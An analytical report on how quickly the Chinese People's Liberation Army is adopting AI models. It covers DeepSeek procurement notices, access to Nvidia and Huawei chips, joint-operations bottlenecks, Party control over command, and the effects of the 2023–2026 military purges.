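One measurable part of the PLA's adoption lag is the time between a model's release and a procurement notice that names it. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. In March, 40 to 70 days later, a military unit in Anhui Province published a notice for a cyber range that had to "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models". The earliest procurement document Haver cites that names DeepSeek dates from February, within 39 days of R1's release, though it may refer to the earlier V3 model.

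Demand for a new model can thus form within weeks, even in an organization that updates its doctrine about once every twenty years. But adding a model's name to a notice is easy. The unit in Anhui had probably planned its cyber range before R1 existed and mentioned DeepSeek because it was being widely discussed. The notice doesn't show that a supplier delivered the range, that the integration worked, or that anyone has trained on it. If the contract had the three-to-six-month deadline common in PLA requests, delivery would have come in the summer of 2025 at the earliest, and learning to use the range would have taken longer.

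The PLA could act this quickly because the weights were public. With a closed model, a user sends each question to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse service or read the questions. Anthropic, for instance, does not offer Claude commercially in China. A military unit can download DeepSeek's weights and copy them to a network with no internet connection. It needs no account or contract with DeepSeek, and nobody can cut it off later. It can also fine-tune its copy on secret documents without showing them to anyone.

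Getting access to a model therefore adds almost no time to *A*(PLA), the PLA's adoption lag, as long as good Chinese models have open weights and the unit has suitable machines. But the unit has to maintain its own copy. If the model is on an isolated network, someone has to bring in the files for each new version and test them.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third on an index of model intelligence by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released newer models, The Korea Times reports. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile".

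A rank can't be converted into months, but release dates give a rough estimate of the gap for one kind of ability. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. By comparison, the six-month lag that *AI 2027* gives its fictional Chinese company in mid-2026 looks reasonable. But one pair of releases doesn't establish the average gap, and the two models were not equally good at everything.

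Distillation may partly explain why the lag is short. US security agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" campaigns. Moonshot denies that it built K3 this way, and China's government rejects the accusations. To the extent that the accusations are true, Chinese companies would find it easier to stay a few months behind than to overtake, because distillation relies on a model that already exists.

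The PLA's capability lag may be longer than that of China as a whole. A research laboratory that asked for chips in May 2025 planned to use DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, which are much smaller than the full R1. A unit that installed a model in early 2025 and never replaced it would, by late 2026, be using a model more than a year and a half old, regardless of how well K3 ranked. *C* in the first section's formula would have to include that delay too.

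How much Chinese models' lag matters depends on the task. Last year's model may be good enough for translating foreign news but could be useless for attacking a network that newer AI defends. CNAS (2026), a US research institute, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do and not only by how far they trail, and finds that these systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations.

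### The chips to run them

A copied model needs hardware with enough memory to hold it. DeepSeek-70B has 70 billion parameters, and at two bytes each they take up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs two chips. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs at least nine H100s, even at one byte each. (Both figures leave out the working memory a model needs while it answers.)

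The laboratory in McFaul and Bresnick's example asked for sixteen H100s to support research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling. Those chips could run eight copies of DeepSeek-70B or one copy of the full R1. A single copy can serve several people at once, so a headquarters might need only a few dozen chips. Giving the whole PLA access, or running thousands of agents around the clock, would take far more chips.

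Chinese suppliers increasingly offer Huawei hardware to run these models. 100 Trust builds its machines mainly around Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips, and PLA researchers credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on chips like these. Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA relied more on contractors who claim to use only domestic hardware, which Reuters could not independently confirm.

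Military researchers still prefer Nvidia chips. Over two years, Reuters found 35 patent applications from the National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with defense ties that referred to Nvidia's A100, and 15 that referred to Huawei's Ascend. Reuters could not tell whether the researchers had acquired the Nvidia chips before the United States banned their export in September 2022. Patents also overrepresent older hardware, because inventors describe the machines they already had.

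Other evidence suggests that the PLA has kept trying to get advanced chips. The business intelligence firm WireScreen found that it sought them through a network of institutions and companies between 2019 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026). McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware from 2023 to 2026. In a July 2024 request, a unit wanted to rent 10 million core hours of supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick cannot estimate how many chips the PLA actually uses.

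The US has both loosened and tightened its chip restrictions since the 2022 ban. In December 2025 the Trump administration made it possible for companies to get licenses to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China has asked for clearer limits to keep those chips away from prohibited users such as the PLA. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies using Nvidia chips remotely through data centers in countries such as Malaysia. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports the rule and a congressional commission's finding that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers still trail Nvidia.

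Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, says the country has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications. This is probably true for small projects, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. But a senior colonel at the National University of Defense Technology told Reuters in 2024 that US restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

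McFaul and Bresnick argue that American chips help the PLA directly, when it acquires them, and indirectly, when Chinese companies use them to train models that the PLA adopts. Controls that slow those companies lengthen *C*, but a unit keeps any model it has already downloaded. Controls that keep chips from the PLA would lengthen *A*(PLA) mostly at the end, when a headquarters that has run a successful trial wants to give the tool to every brigade and has to compete with China's AI companies for the hardware.

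## Can the services work together well enough to use AI in joint operations?

A headquarters with enough chips can run DeepSeek on its own files without help from another service, but the PLA's plans for AI in a major war depend on joint operations, in which army, navy, air and missile forces act under one command with shared information. The Department of Defense describes the PLA's core operational concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", as a network of all the services' sensors and weapons. AI would process the network's data quickly enough for commanders to find weak points in the American military system and strike them. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the department's judgment that China is still developing the concepts and capabilities for this kind of warfare.

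The services work together better than they did ten years ago. There is good evidence that they can run large exercises under one command, but much less evidence that they can pass data to each other within minutes, which using AI across the whole force would require.

First, the services need compatible data formats. Suppose the Navy records a ship's latitude as 24 degrees 30 minutes, which is 24.5 in decimal degrees. If the Rocket Force's software reads it as 24.30, it places the ship 12 nautical miles too far south. The services also need networks that connect to each other and keep working when an enemy jams them. They need common procedures, so that a "confirmed" target means the same to a naval officer as to a missile officer. Finally, staffs have to trust each other's information. A missile commander who doubts the Air Force's reports will have them checked again, even if the software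 delivered them quickly.

### From a satellite image to a missile

If a Chinese satellite photographed an American aircraft carrier east of Taiwan and a Rocket Force brigade on the mainland had to hit it, several parts of China's military would be involved. The Aerospace Force presumably runs the satellite, the Information Support Force runs the network, the Eastern Theater Command directs the battle, and the Navy probably knows the most about enemy ships. Wang and colleagues found Chinese research on using AI in nearly every part of the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

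The first handover is from the satellite to the ground. The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* reports a US Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that China had more than 510 reconnaissance satellites in July 2026 and could photograph any place on Earth within 30 minutes. (The Department of Defense counted more than 359 in January 2024 and more than 500 at the end of that year. China launched only 67 in between, so the two counts probably use different definitions.) But the data link could be too slow to send down whole images. Some of the authors Bresnick read complained that sensor platforms often could not send their data to processing centers in real time. AI on the satellite could pick out the ship and send down a small clip instead.

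Next, somebody has to identify the ship. An image-recognition model could do this in seconds, but it would need the Navy's files on what American ships look like and which radar signals they emit. Chinese authors have reported difficulty telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters.

The theater command's joint operations center then combines the satellite's report with those from long-range radar, aircraft and ships. The reported times will differ by minutes and the positions by miles, so software has to work out whether three reports describe three ships or one. AI can help if every report includes an accurate time and an estimate of its error. If one service leaves these out, the carrier may appear on the screen twice.

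The center also has to choose a weapon. Wang and colleagues cite two authors from an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command who propose a system like a ride-hailing app. Headquarters would issue a live list of targets, and software would assign each one to the most suitable weapon from any service. Each service would have to report continuously which of its launchers are loaded, working and in range. The commander might also need the CMC's permission to use the missiles, and software cannot give that permission.

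After launch, the missile may need an update on the carrier's position, and another satellite has to check the damage. Both steps depend on the same links between services as the first report did.

Delays matter because the carrier keeps moving. The area it could be in grows with the square of the time since the image was taken. The times in the table are invented, and the carrier's speed of 30 knots is an assumption.

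| | Staff do each step by hand | AI helps, and all systems connect | AI helps, but one link is manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes from image to launch | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Distance the ship could have moved (nautical miles) | 15 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Area where it could be (square nautical miles) | 707 | 64 | 284 |

In the last column, an officer has to telephone another service with the position, and somebody there types it in and checks it. This adds only ten minutes, but it makes the area more than four times as large. (The missile's flight adds more time in all three cases, though its own sensor can search part of the area.)

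An airfield doesn't move, so the PLA can prepare a strike on it months in advance and tolerate a slow handover.

### Ten years of reform

Before 2016, seven Army-dominated military regions were each responsible for defending part of China. In peacetime, the Navy and Air Force largely controlled their own ships and aircraft. Reforms that began in 2015 replaced the regions with five theater commands, each with a joint headquarters that controls units from several services even in peacetime.

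The theater commands operated for more than four years without doctrine written for them, because the PLA's previous doctrine dated from 1999. The Joint Operations Outline of November 2020, a trial version, was the first to give them guidance, including on who has the right to command what. The Department of Defense reported in December 2025 that the PLA was still issuing dozens of more detailed texts under it. China's National Defense University changed its joint command course in 2021, and in at least one version officers must act as a theater commander in three scenarios. Software that assigns targets across services also needs rules about who commands what, so it could hardly have worked properly before those rules existed.

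The reforms also brought space, cyber and electronic warfare together in the Strategic Support Force. When China dissolved it in April 2024, the new Information Support Force took charge of the PLA's networks. This could help with AI, because one organization can now set a data standard for everyone and be held responsible for the result. But separate forces now run the satellites and the networks, so the breakup may have added a handover to the ship example. The PLA would also need to sort out any software, passwords and procedures that the old force had developed for its own use.

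In June 2025 a college of the National University of Defense Technology became the Information Support Force's own engineering university. It offers ten majors, including big data and data links. The change gives the school a higher rank but doesn't immediately give the PLA more graduates.

### What the Taiwan exercises show

The Department of Defense sees progress in the exercises around Taiwan. The Eastern Theater Command's joint operations center led both large exercises in 2024. In May, JOINT SWORD 2024A included Taiwan's offshore islands for the first time and brought in the China Coast Guard, which the department considers an improvement in command and control over the 2023 exercise. In October, JOINT SWORD 2024B tested cooperation across domains and emphasized coordination between several theater commands. T2COM G-2 (2026), a US Army intelligence office, also credits a decade of training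 reforms with major improvements in the PLA's joint operations.

More recent evidence is mixed. The PLA launched another exercise, Justice Mission 2025, in late December 2025, with zones closed for live fire, according to 1945's *The Pentagon’s New China Report* (2025). But the PLA seems to have become slower to start such exercises. *Scale of Xi’s military purges could hinder China’s ability to fight* (Lendon and McCarthy, 2026) cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US research institute, which found that the PLA took four days to launch an exercise in response to an action by Taiwan in 2024. In 2025, it took 19 days for one exercise and 12 for another.

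Bonny Lin, who co-wrote the study, thinks the purge of senior officers may explain the delay. This is plausible because every theater command had lost leaders, though three exercises are too few to establish it and Beijing may have waited for diplomatic reasons. The study also found that major exercises had become fewer and smaller, according to The Cipher Brief's *China’s Military Purges Were Larger Than We Thought*. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), an analysis from the US Marine Corps University, predicts that the purge will make it harder for theater commands to lead large joint operations but have little effect on ordinary units' ability to fight. Weaker theater commands would be bad for AI that connects the services, since it depends heavily on their headquarters.

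A US congressional commission found that the operations grew again in 2026, in both scale and sophistication, despite the purges (Gertz, *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*). Scale is a poor measure of how well the services cooperate, because their ships and aircraft can be at sea on the same day without exchanging any data. Chinese activity in the Western Pacific surged in October and November 2026, but *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* (Yang, 2026) concludes that it was probably several overlapping operations and not one coordinated exercise.

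Even a well-coordinated exercise reveals little about the ship example. Commanders know the date, they can agree on routes and radio frequencies beforehand, and nobody seriously jams the network. The PLA may have practiced passing targets between services, but outsiders who track ships and aircraft can't see how many minutes it took.

Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) come closest to judging this in *Peace Disease*, a CSIS report for which they interviewed military operators from the United States, Taiwan and four other countries who had dealt with the PLA directly. They expect the standing joint commands to improve cooperation, but think the PLA would probably still have trouble with joint operations in a major war because it also has to change its institutions, culture and ideas about command. They think it could face serious challenges in "dynamic targeting", which means quickly identifying,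 hitting and assessing targets that were not planned in advance, such as a moving carrier.

They chose to study the PLA's weaknesses because they think most work on it concentrates on its strengths, and they add that every military would struggle in such a war. The Department of Defense rates the PLA more highly, judging that Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. The two assessments are compatible if the PLA is much better at hitting bases than at hitting moving ships.

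### What Chinese authors complained about, before and after 2023

The reviews of Chinese military writing by Bresnick and by Wang and colleagues cover periods on either side of 2023, so comparing them gives some idea of what changed.

| Problem | 59 articles, 2020 to 2022 (Bresnick) | More than 100 articles, January 2024 to July 2025 (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Combining data | Services don't share it easily, and readings from radar, cameras and sonar are hard to merge | Researchers propose ways to merge it and to plan missions across domains |
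| Data links | Low bandwidth, long delays, jamming | The same problems, with proposed technical solutions |
| Standards | Developers work in "scattered and chaotic conditions" | Proposals for common measurement rules and shared test data |
| Training data | No recent combat, and exercises that are too mild | Still scarce, for example underwater and in complex air combat |
| People | Not analyzed | Too little understanding of AI among decision-makers |

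None of the earlier problems has disappeared. The main change is that the later authors spend more time on solutions. For example, they publish algorithms for combining sensor data, which earlier authors complained was hard to do. That may be progress, but the samples also differ. Bresnick concentrated on articles that discussed obstacles, while Wang and colleagues looked more generally at how the PLA wants to use AI. The concern about people may not be new either, since Bresnick came across worries about the workforce but left them out of his analysis.

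Wang and colleagues found reports from PLA units in several regions that were using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using it for the faster decisions that the ship example requires. We would expect this difference if cooperation between services were a main obstacle, because a warehouse can track its spare parts without help from another service.

Drone swarms are further along than AI that connects the services. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing software that let one operator control more than 200 drones. But a swarm's developers can give every drone the same radio and data format from the start, while a theater command has to connect systems that different services bought in different decades.

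The US military has this problem too. Some Chinese authors believe it postponed expanding its uncrewed forces because its systems did not work together well enough. Poor connections between services therefore lengthen both *A*(PLA) and *A*(US), but they probably lengthen the American lag less, because the US military has run joint operations in several recent wars.

### Learning from wars that never happened

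According to the CSIS report behind *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026), China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam, and performed relatively poorly. Even its training lacks the "smell of gunpowder". RAND (2025) notes that outsiders therefore have no direct evidence of how well the PLA would fight, and that studying its doctrine and exercises instead has produced results that are "mixed at best". Analysts can overestimate or underestimate an army, and many greatly overestimated Russia's before it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

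The lack of combat also leaves the PLA short of examples AI could learn from. A model that recognizes enemy ships can learn from peacetime photographs, and China's patrols presumably collect many. But a model that advises a theater commander needs examples of how an enemy jams, uses decoys and retreats under attack. Some writers Bresnick cites point out that even data from a battle is hard to label correctly, because of confusion and deception. If a ship stops transmitting after a strike, the missile may have destroyed its radar, or the crew may have switched it off.

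Simulation is the obvious substitute for real data. Programmers write rules for how ships, missiles and sensors behave, run thousands of simulated battles, and train a model on the results. The Department of Defense reports that the PLA relies on simulations and wargames to test its plans and doctrine, and is almost certainly adding AI to them. The PLA also trains professional "blue forces" that imitate American equipment, organization and tactics. Researchers have proposed ways to manage with less real data, such as supplementing it with artificial data, adapting existing models with a few examples, and using game theory.

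A simulated battle is only as accurate as its assumptions. Suppose a simulator assumes that a decoy fools each missile 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the PLA fires two missiles, both fail only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so a model trained there will learn that two are enough. If American decoys actually work 40% of the time, both missiles fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Running the simulator a million more times would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it, because every run would use the same wrong assumption about decoys.

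Blue forces help because people can try things the programmers did not think of, but they still have to guess at secret American equipment and may hesitate to embarrass a senior commander. Joint operations make the problem harder because the simulator also has to represent how the PLA's own services fail each other, such as how often the Navy reports late. The PLA could measure these failures in exercises if units reported their mistakes honestly.

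The shortage of combat data affects some uses of AI much more than others. Simulation predicts a missile's flight path well, because engineers know the physics and can check the result on a test range, but it is much worse at predicting an American admiral's decisions. The United States has no data from a war with China either, though it has much more recent experience of connecting sensors and weapons in combat.

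### Is the self-criticism partly a ritual?

Much of the case against the PLA comes from the PLA itself. Its best-known slogan about its officers, the "five incapables", refers to officers who cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, decide on an operation, deploy forces or deal with the unexpected. All five abilities matter in the ship example, where an officer may have a few minutes to decide whether to believe a report from another service.

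The slogans may exaggerate the force's failings, because they are part of campaigns to improve it and those campaigns have to identify faults to correct. Officers can also repeat the official phrases without risk to show loyalty. The "five incapables" slogan gives no numbers, so it can't show whether a tenth of officers or most of them have these failings, or whether the share has fallen since the phrase appeared.

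The US Department of Defense's 2023 report listed five of the slogans, including the "two inabilities" and the "two big gaps", and concluded that they "represent genuine anxieties" among China's leaders, according to the Taipei Times (2023). It also expected the criticism to speed up modernization, which is an important point in the PLA's favor, since a military that names its problems is more likely to fix them. But leaders can be sincerely anxious and still misjudge how bad the problems are.

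Specific complaints are better evidence than slogans, because no campaign requires a naval academy to write that some data is on paper, or an engineer to explain why sonar and radar readings are hard to combine. These authors may want money for their own research, which is a reason to discount their complaints somewhat. But Jones and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about joint operations, partly from interviews with foreigners, who take no part in the ritual criticism. Criticism can also understate a problem as well as overstate it, since political fear leads some units to falsify their reports.

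The "five incapables" probably deserve little weight. The problems with data and connections seem real, but their size is uncertain. Some of this may already be out of date.

### Could AI repair the coordination?

Some Chinese analysts think China lacks the ability to fight jointly and hope AI will provide it. They therefore would not wait for the services to cooperate better before adopting AI.

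Even today's models could plausibly solve part of the problem. A language model can write software that converts the Navy's data format into the Rocket Force's, and can do the same for hundreds of pairs of systems without waiting for a common standard. It can also identify reports that probably describe the same ship, and explain one service's jargon to another. No service has much reason to do this tedious work for the others, but with AI it takes little effort.

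AI could also help weak officers with some of the "five incapables", since it can describe a situation and suggest where to deploy forces. It is less useful to an officer who can't make a decision, because he still has to choose between the options it gives him. Unexpected situations are difficult for both the officer and the AI, because the training data is least likely to include them.

Wang and colleagues, describing the models of late 2025, make a similar distinction. They think existing AI is well suited to finding and classifying targets, but that automating decisions in battle will require a large improvement, because current models lack a robust understanding of how the world works. The AGI that the scenarios predict would presumably overcome that limit.

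Other obstacles would remain even with a much better model. The model couldn't send data over a link the enemy has jammed, although it could make better use of the little that gets through. It also couldn't ensure that a service hands over complete files, even if the CMC ordered the service to, because the service might leave out whatever makes it look bad.

The PLA would also have to test whether the repairs work. If AI writes 200 converters and one confuses two ways of recording latitude, the mistake may stay hidden until a missile misses. Engineers can catch many such errors by running old data through the new software, and AI can help them. Testing whether officers from different services will act on each other's information requires joint exercises. The PLA held two large ones around Taiwan in 2024 and two in 2025. At that rate, software that AI wrote in a day would get only a few realistic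 tests before the next generation of models replaced it. The PLA could hold more large exercises, and smaller ones would also help.

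## Does Party control over command slow or speed the use of AI?

Officers from different services will act on each other's data only if somebody has the authority to make them try, and in China that authority belongs to the Party. Party control probably speeds the adoption of AI that lets leaders in Beijing see more and check on their officers, but probably slows the adoption of AI that would act without permission or let a junior officer do so. Both judgments involve a good deal of inference, since there is no public account of a PLA command using such a system in a real decision.

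### Two leaders for every unit

Under what the Party calls the chairman responsibility system, Xi has the final word on major military matters, and the other members of the CMC advise him and carry out his decisions.

Below him, two officers of equal standing lead each large unit. The commander handles operations and training, and the political commissar handles personnel, propaganda and loyalty to the Party. Both sit on the unit's Party committee, usually with the commissar as secretary and the commander as his deputy. The committee makes major decisions collectively, and each officer then carries out the part in his field. In an emergency, the two officers can act first and report to the committee afterwards.

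Suppose the Eastern Theater Command wants to move a missile brigade during a crisis. Its staff gathers reports and drafts options, the commander and commissar discuss them, and the Party committee chooses one. The Central Military Commission may have to approve it. The order then goes to the brigade, which has its own commander, commissar and committee. Decision-support software, which assesses a situation and proposes options, would help the staff with the first step.

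As a hypothetical example, suppose the staff work takes six hours, the committee's discussions at the theater command take two, and the CMC takes four. Software that cuts the staff work to half an hour would shorten the whole process from 12 hours to 6.5. The committee and the CMC would then account for 92% of the time, up from half, so an even faster model could save at most another half hour.

Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army officer who served as an attaché in Beijing, makes a similar point. The Washington Times (2025) reports his view that giving commissars equal authority makes rapid joint operations harder, and that the problem will grow as AI requires faster and less centralized responses. He says only that dual command "may hinder" such decisions, and a Party committee can get around the problem by approving rules in advance, for example on which incoming missiles a ship's defenses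 may shoot at automatically. Other militaries also need permission from above for their most dangerous moves, so Party rule accounts for only part of the six hours.

### Distrust as a reason to buy AI

Leaders who do not trust their officers could see AI as a way to manage without them. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul make this case from thousands of PLA procurement requests in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article copied on QOSHE. They write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear it could not keep up in a fast-moving war, so the PLA may be tempted to use decision-support systems as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), Nouwens adds disloyalty as a motive. She writes that if corruption at high rank continues, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command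 to get around officers it doubts, though she thinks such a system is a long way off.

The military could use AI to check on officers or to replace their judgment. If a brigade reports that all its vehicles are ready, software could compare the claim with the brigade's fuel use and orders for spare parts. If AI replaced officers' judgment, the software would in effect pick the plan.

Some evidence suggests that the PLA wants the first, such as the request for security-risk scores that Probasco and colleagues found. No comparable evidence exists for the second. The PLA often requests decision-support systems, but a military that trusts its officers buys these too, so the requests don't show why the PLA wants them. As Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul point out, the Pentagon has its own AI projects for operational planning and targeting, and some PLA requests closely resemble an American program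 for connecting the services. Their inference that the PLA distrusts its officers fits with its complaints about them (such as the "five incapables"), but the procurement records would look much the same without that distrust.

### Distrust as a reason to refuse it

Party leaders might refuse to hand decisions to an AI model they cannot inspect. The Party disciplines officers by threatening their careers and freedom, but it cannot threaten a model this way. If a model made a disastrous choice, the Party would have to look for a person to blame.

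Many Chinese defense experts worry about losing control. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* describes Bresnick's review of more than 50 Chinese academic articles, many of which express concern that AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation. *China Bets Big on Military AI*, also by Bresnick, suggests that centralized decision-making may keep the PLA from getting much out of decision-support systems. A theater commander gains little from seeing a good option early if he has to wait for Beijing to approve it.

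This caution is easiest to see with nuclear weapons. Xi and President Biden agreed in Peru in November 2024 not to give AI control of them. Since Biden made the same promise, the caution cannot be peculiar to one-party rule. Wortzel finds a much more aggressive push at lower levels of command, where Chinese military authors want autonomous weapons and AI throughout the kill chain. If he is right, the fear of losing control limits the use of AI in a few very important decisions and leaves most others open to it.

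A separate worry is that a model will produce politically unacceptable content. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", but they exempt models that an organization keeps for its own use. Nouwens lists political risk among the obstacles to AI-enabled command. It is unclear how the PLA handles this risk in practice. A unit that downloads a DeepSeek model also gets whatever refusals the developer trained into it. The unit could retrain the model to remove them, but the officer who ordered this would be responsible for the model's later output.

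This matters a great deal when a military staff asks a model how the people of Taiwan would react to a blockade or why last month's exercise went badly, though not for software that recognizes ships. A model that avoids sensitive answers would be useless to that staff, but they could get into trouble for using one that gives them.

### What the PLA's newspaper prints

Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, compared the idea that AI could replace officers with what the PLA says in public. In a study published in August 2026, he searched the full text of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He used keywords to narrow these to about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. He then used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to count articles that explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility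 for it, to a human commander. He found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

That is a 3.4-fold increase, but mostly because the newspaper wrote more about AI. Articles mentioning AI or uncrewed systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the affirmations rose from 4.7% to 6.1% of that total. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the affirmations' share of those rose only slightly. The PLA has kept its position as its enthusiasm for AI has grown, which is Lim's main point, but it has not become much more insistent.

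Professional arguments, about the battlefield and the chain of command, outnumber arguments about Party control by more than 20 to one. According to the newspaper, only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Lim concludes that if AI is replacing weak commanders, the leadership is imposing the change on an institution that publicly rejects it.

He is careful not to treat authorized articles as evidence of what officers believe. His method counts phrases, which writers may repeat out of habit. A more serious problem is that formal authority reveals little about who really decides. A tired commander who accepts the software's first option every time still formally makes the decision, and the newspaper could keep affirming the commander's authority indefinitely. The counts are decent evidence that the PLA won't openly delegate command to machines, but weak evidence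 of how much its officers will rely on them.

### Fear and false reports

Lim also argues that an officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a strong reason to report that his unit is ready when it isn't. If the PLA feeds such reports to an AI, the AI will learn from them and give flawed advice that looks objective. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* makes much the same argument about intelligence officers who filter out bad news, though it offers little direct evidence that such filtering has distorted a military AI.

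A made-up example shows how much damage false readiness reports could do. Suppose 40 of 100 brigades are not ready for war. If one in ten of the unready brigades lies, headquarters receives 64 reports of readiness, of which 4 (6%) are false. If fear raises the rate of lying to one in two, headquarters receives 80 reports, of which 20 (25%) are false. If a planning system relied on those 80 reports, a quarter of the brigades it counted as ready would fail to perform.

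Official sources contain evidence of false reporting. Disciplinary regulations issued by the CMC at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". In the *PLA Daily*, Lim found the term for data fabrication six times in all of 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. The newspaper also discusses the technical quality of AI training data at length, in about 340 articles over the whole period. But he found no article saying that officers who fear a purge might spoil the data. PLA writers may not have made this connection, or they may not be allowed to print it, and Lim does not claim to know which.

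None of these figures measures how often units lie, or whether they lie more than they did before the purges. More articles about fabrication could even mean that the PLA is getting stricter about it.

The problem also affects some systems far more than others, as Lim acknowledges. Software that tracks submarines learns from sonar recordings, which nobody has a career reason to falsify. The systems most at risk draw on readiness assessments, supply records and personnel files, which are also the records a distrustful leader would most want a machine to examine. Lim may be too pessimistic about these systems, because a model that can learn from false reports can also be used to detect them. If a model compared readiness reports with fuel deliveries, a brigade would have to falsify both to fool it, and perhaps the supply depot's books too. The first inspections would still need people on the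 ground to establish which reports were true.

### The purges

The chronology below shows where the fear comes from. It combines The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) with accounts from China Leadership Monitor, Lim and Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Xi removes the leaders of the Rocket Force |
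| October 2023 | Li Shangfu loses his post as defense minister |
| October 2025 | The Party expels nine officers, including CMC members He Weidong and Miao Hua and the head of the Eastern Theater Command |
| January 24, 2026 | The defense ministry announces investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior officer, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff |
| August 28, 2026 | The national legislature removes Zhang and Liu from the state CMC, which mirrors the Party's |
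| September 21, 2026 | The Politburo approves their expulsion from the Party |
| October 29, 2026 | The Party's Central Committee confirms 33 expulsions of civilian and military leaders |

The official explanation is that Zhang and Liu formed "self-serving cliques", were disloyal to the Party and took bribes to arrange promotions. Pacific Forum's *Xi Jinping's Latest Purge* (2026) offers another, that Zhang and other generals with war experience kept questioning whether the PLA could be ready by 2027. Both could be true, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

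Counts of purged officers vary because many officers disappear without an official announcement. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* lists 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who are missing or may have been purged, based mainly on their absence from meetings. News reports sometimes add the two figures and describe all 101 officers as removed. In *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, Fravel calculates that the purges have affected about 52% of the PLA's leadership positions, including the commander and commissar of every service and theater command. Commissars are supposed to ensure everyone else's loyalty, so Xi evidently distrusts them as well as the commanders.

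Of the six officers who served with Xi on the Central Military Commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains, and his career was in discipline inspection. Lim writes that the commission cannot function as a Party committee with only Xi and Zhang as members. In August 2026 the post of chief of joint staff was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution, and a deputy ran the Political Work Department. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the key leadership positions had permanent holders.

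Xi has filled some vacancies since the summer. In July he appointed a new air force commander and a new head of military discipline, according to The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026). Observers inferred who probably leads the theater commands from officers' insignia and seating at the Central Committee's October meeting. UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China's plenum* names likely holders for nine of the ten commander and commissar posts, all but the Southern Theater Command's commissar. Beijing has not announced these appointments, and some may be temporary.

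The Central Committee's October plenum put Zhang Shengmin on the Politburo but filled none of the vacant seats on the Central Military Commission (CMC), according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). People's Daily Online's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the meeting's official summary, claims that the Party has removed serious hidden dangers from the military. But the navy's commander and the air force's commissar did not attend. IANS's *Empty seats at China’s plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* relays an analysis in *The Diplomat* that takes such absences as a sign that the investigations are far from over and expects Xi to rebuild the CMC at the Party congress in 2027.

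### What the purges have done to AI programs

Little is known about this. The published charges against Zhang and Liu do not mention AI. One purged officer, Ju Qiansheng, had a clear connection to it. He used to command the Strategic Support Force, which apparently led the PLA's AI development until 2024. Zee News' *Xi purges China's top generals, including Galwan commander who led PLA* reports that he lost his seat in the legislature in August 2026. That doesn't show that any program he oversaw was at fault or has stopped. Units kept asking for AI products throughout the purges, so small purchases apparently do not depend on who sits on the CMC.

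The other effects are conjecture, and they could slow or speed adoption. Projects that involve several services seem the most likely to be delayed, because someone has to order the Navy, for example, to hand over its files, and an acting chief who may soon be replaced has little reason to start that fight. On the other hand, if officers really did buy their promotions, some of their replacements should be more competent. Removing generals who doubted the 2027 deadline could also speed up the introduction of AI, though partly because they would have insisted on proper tests.

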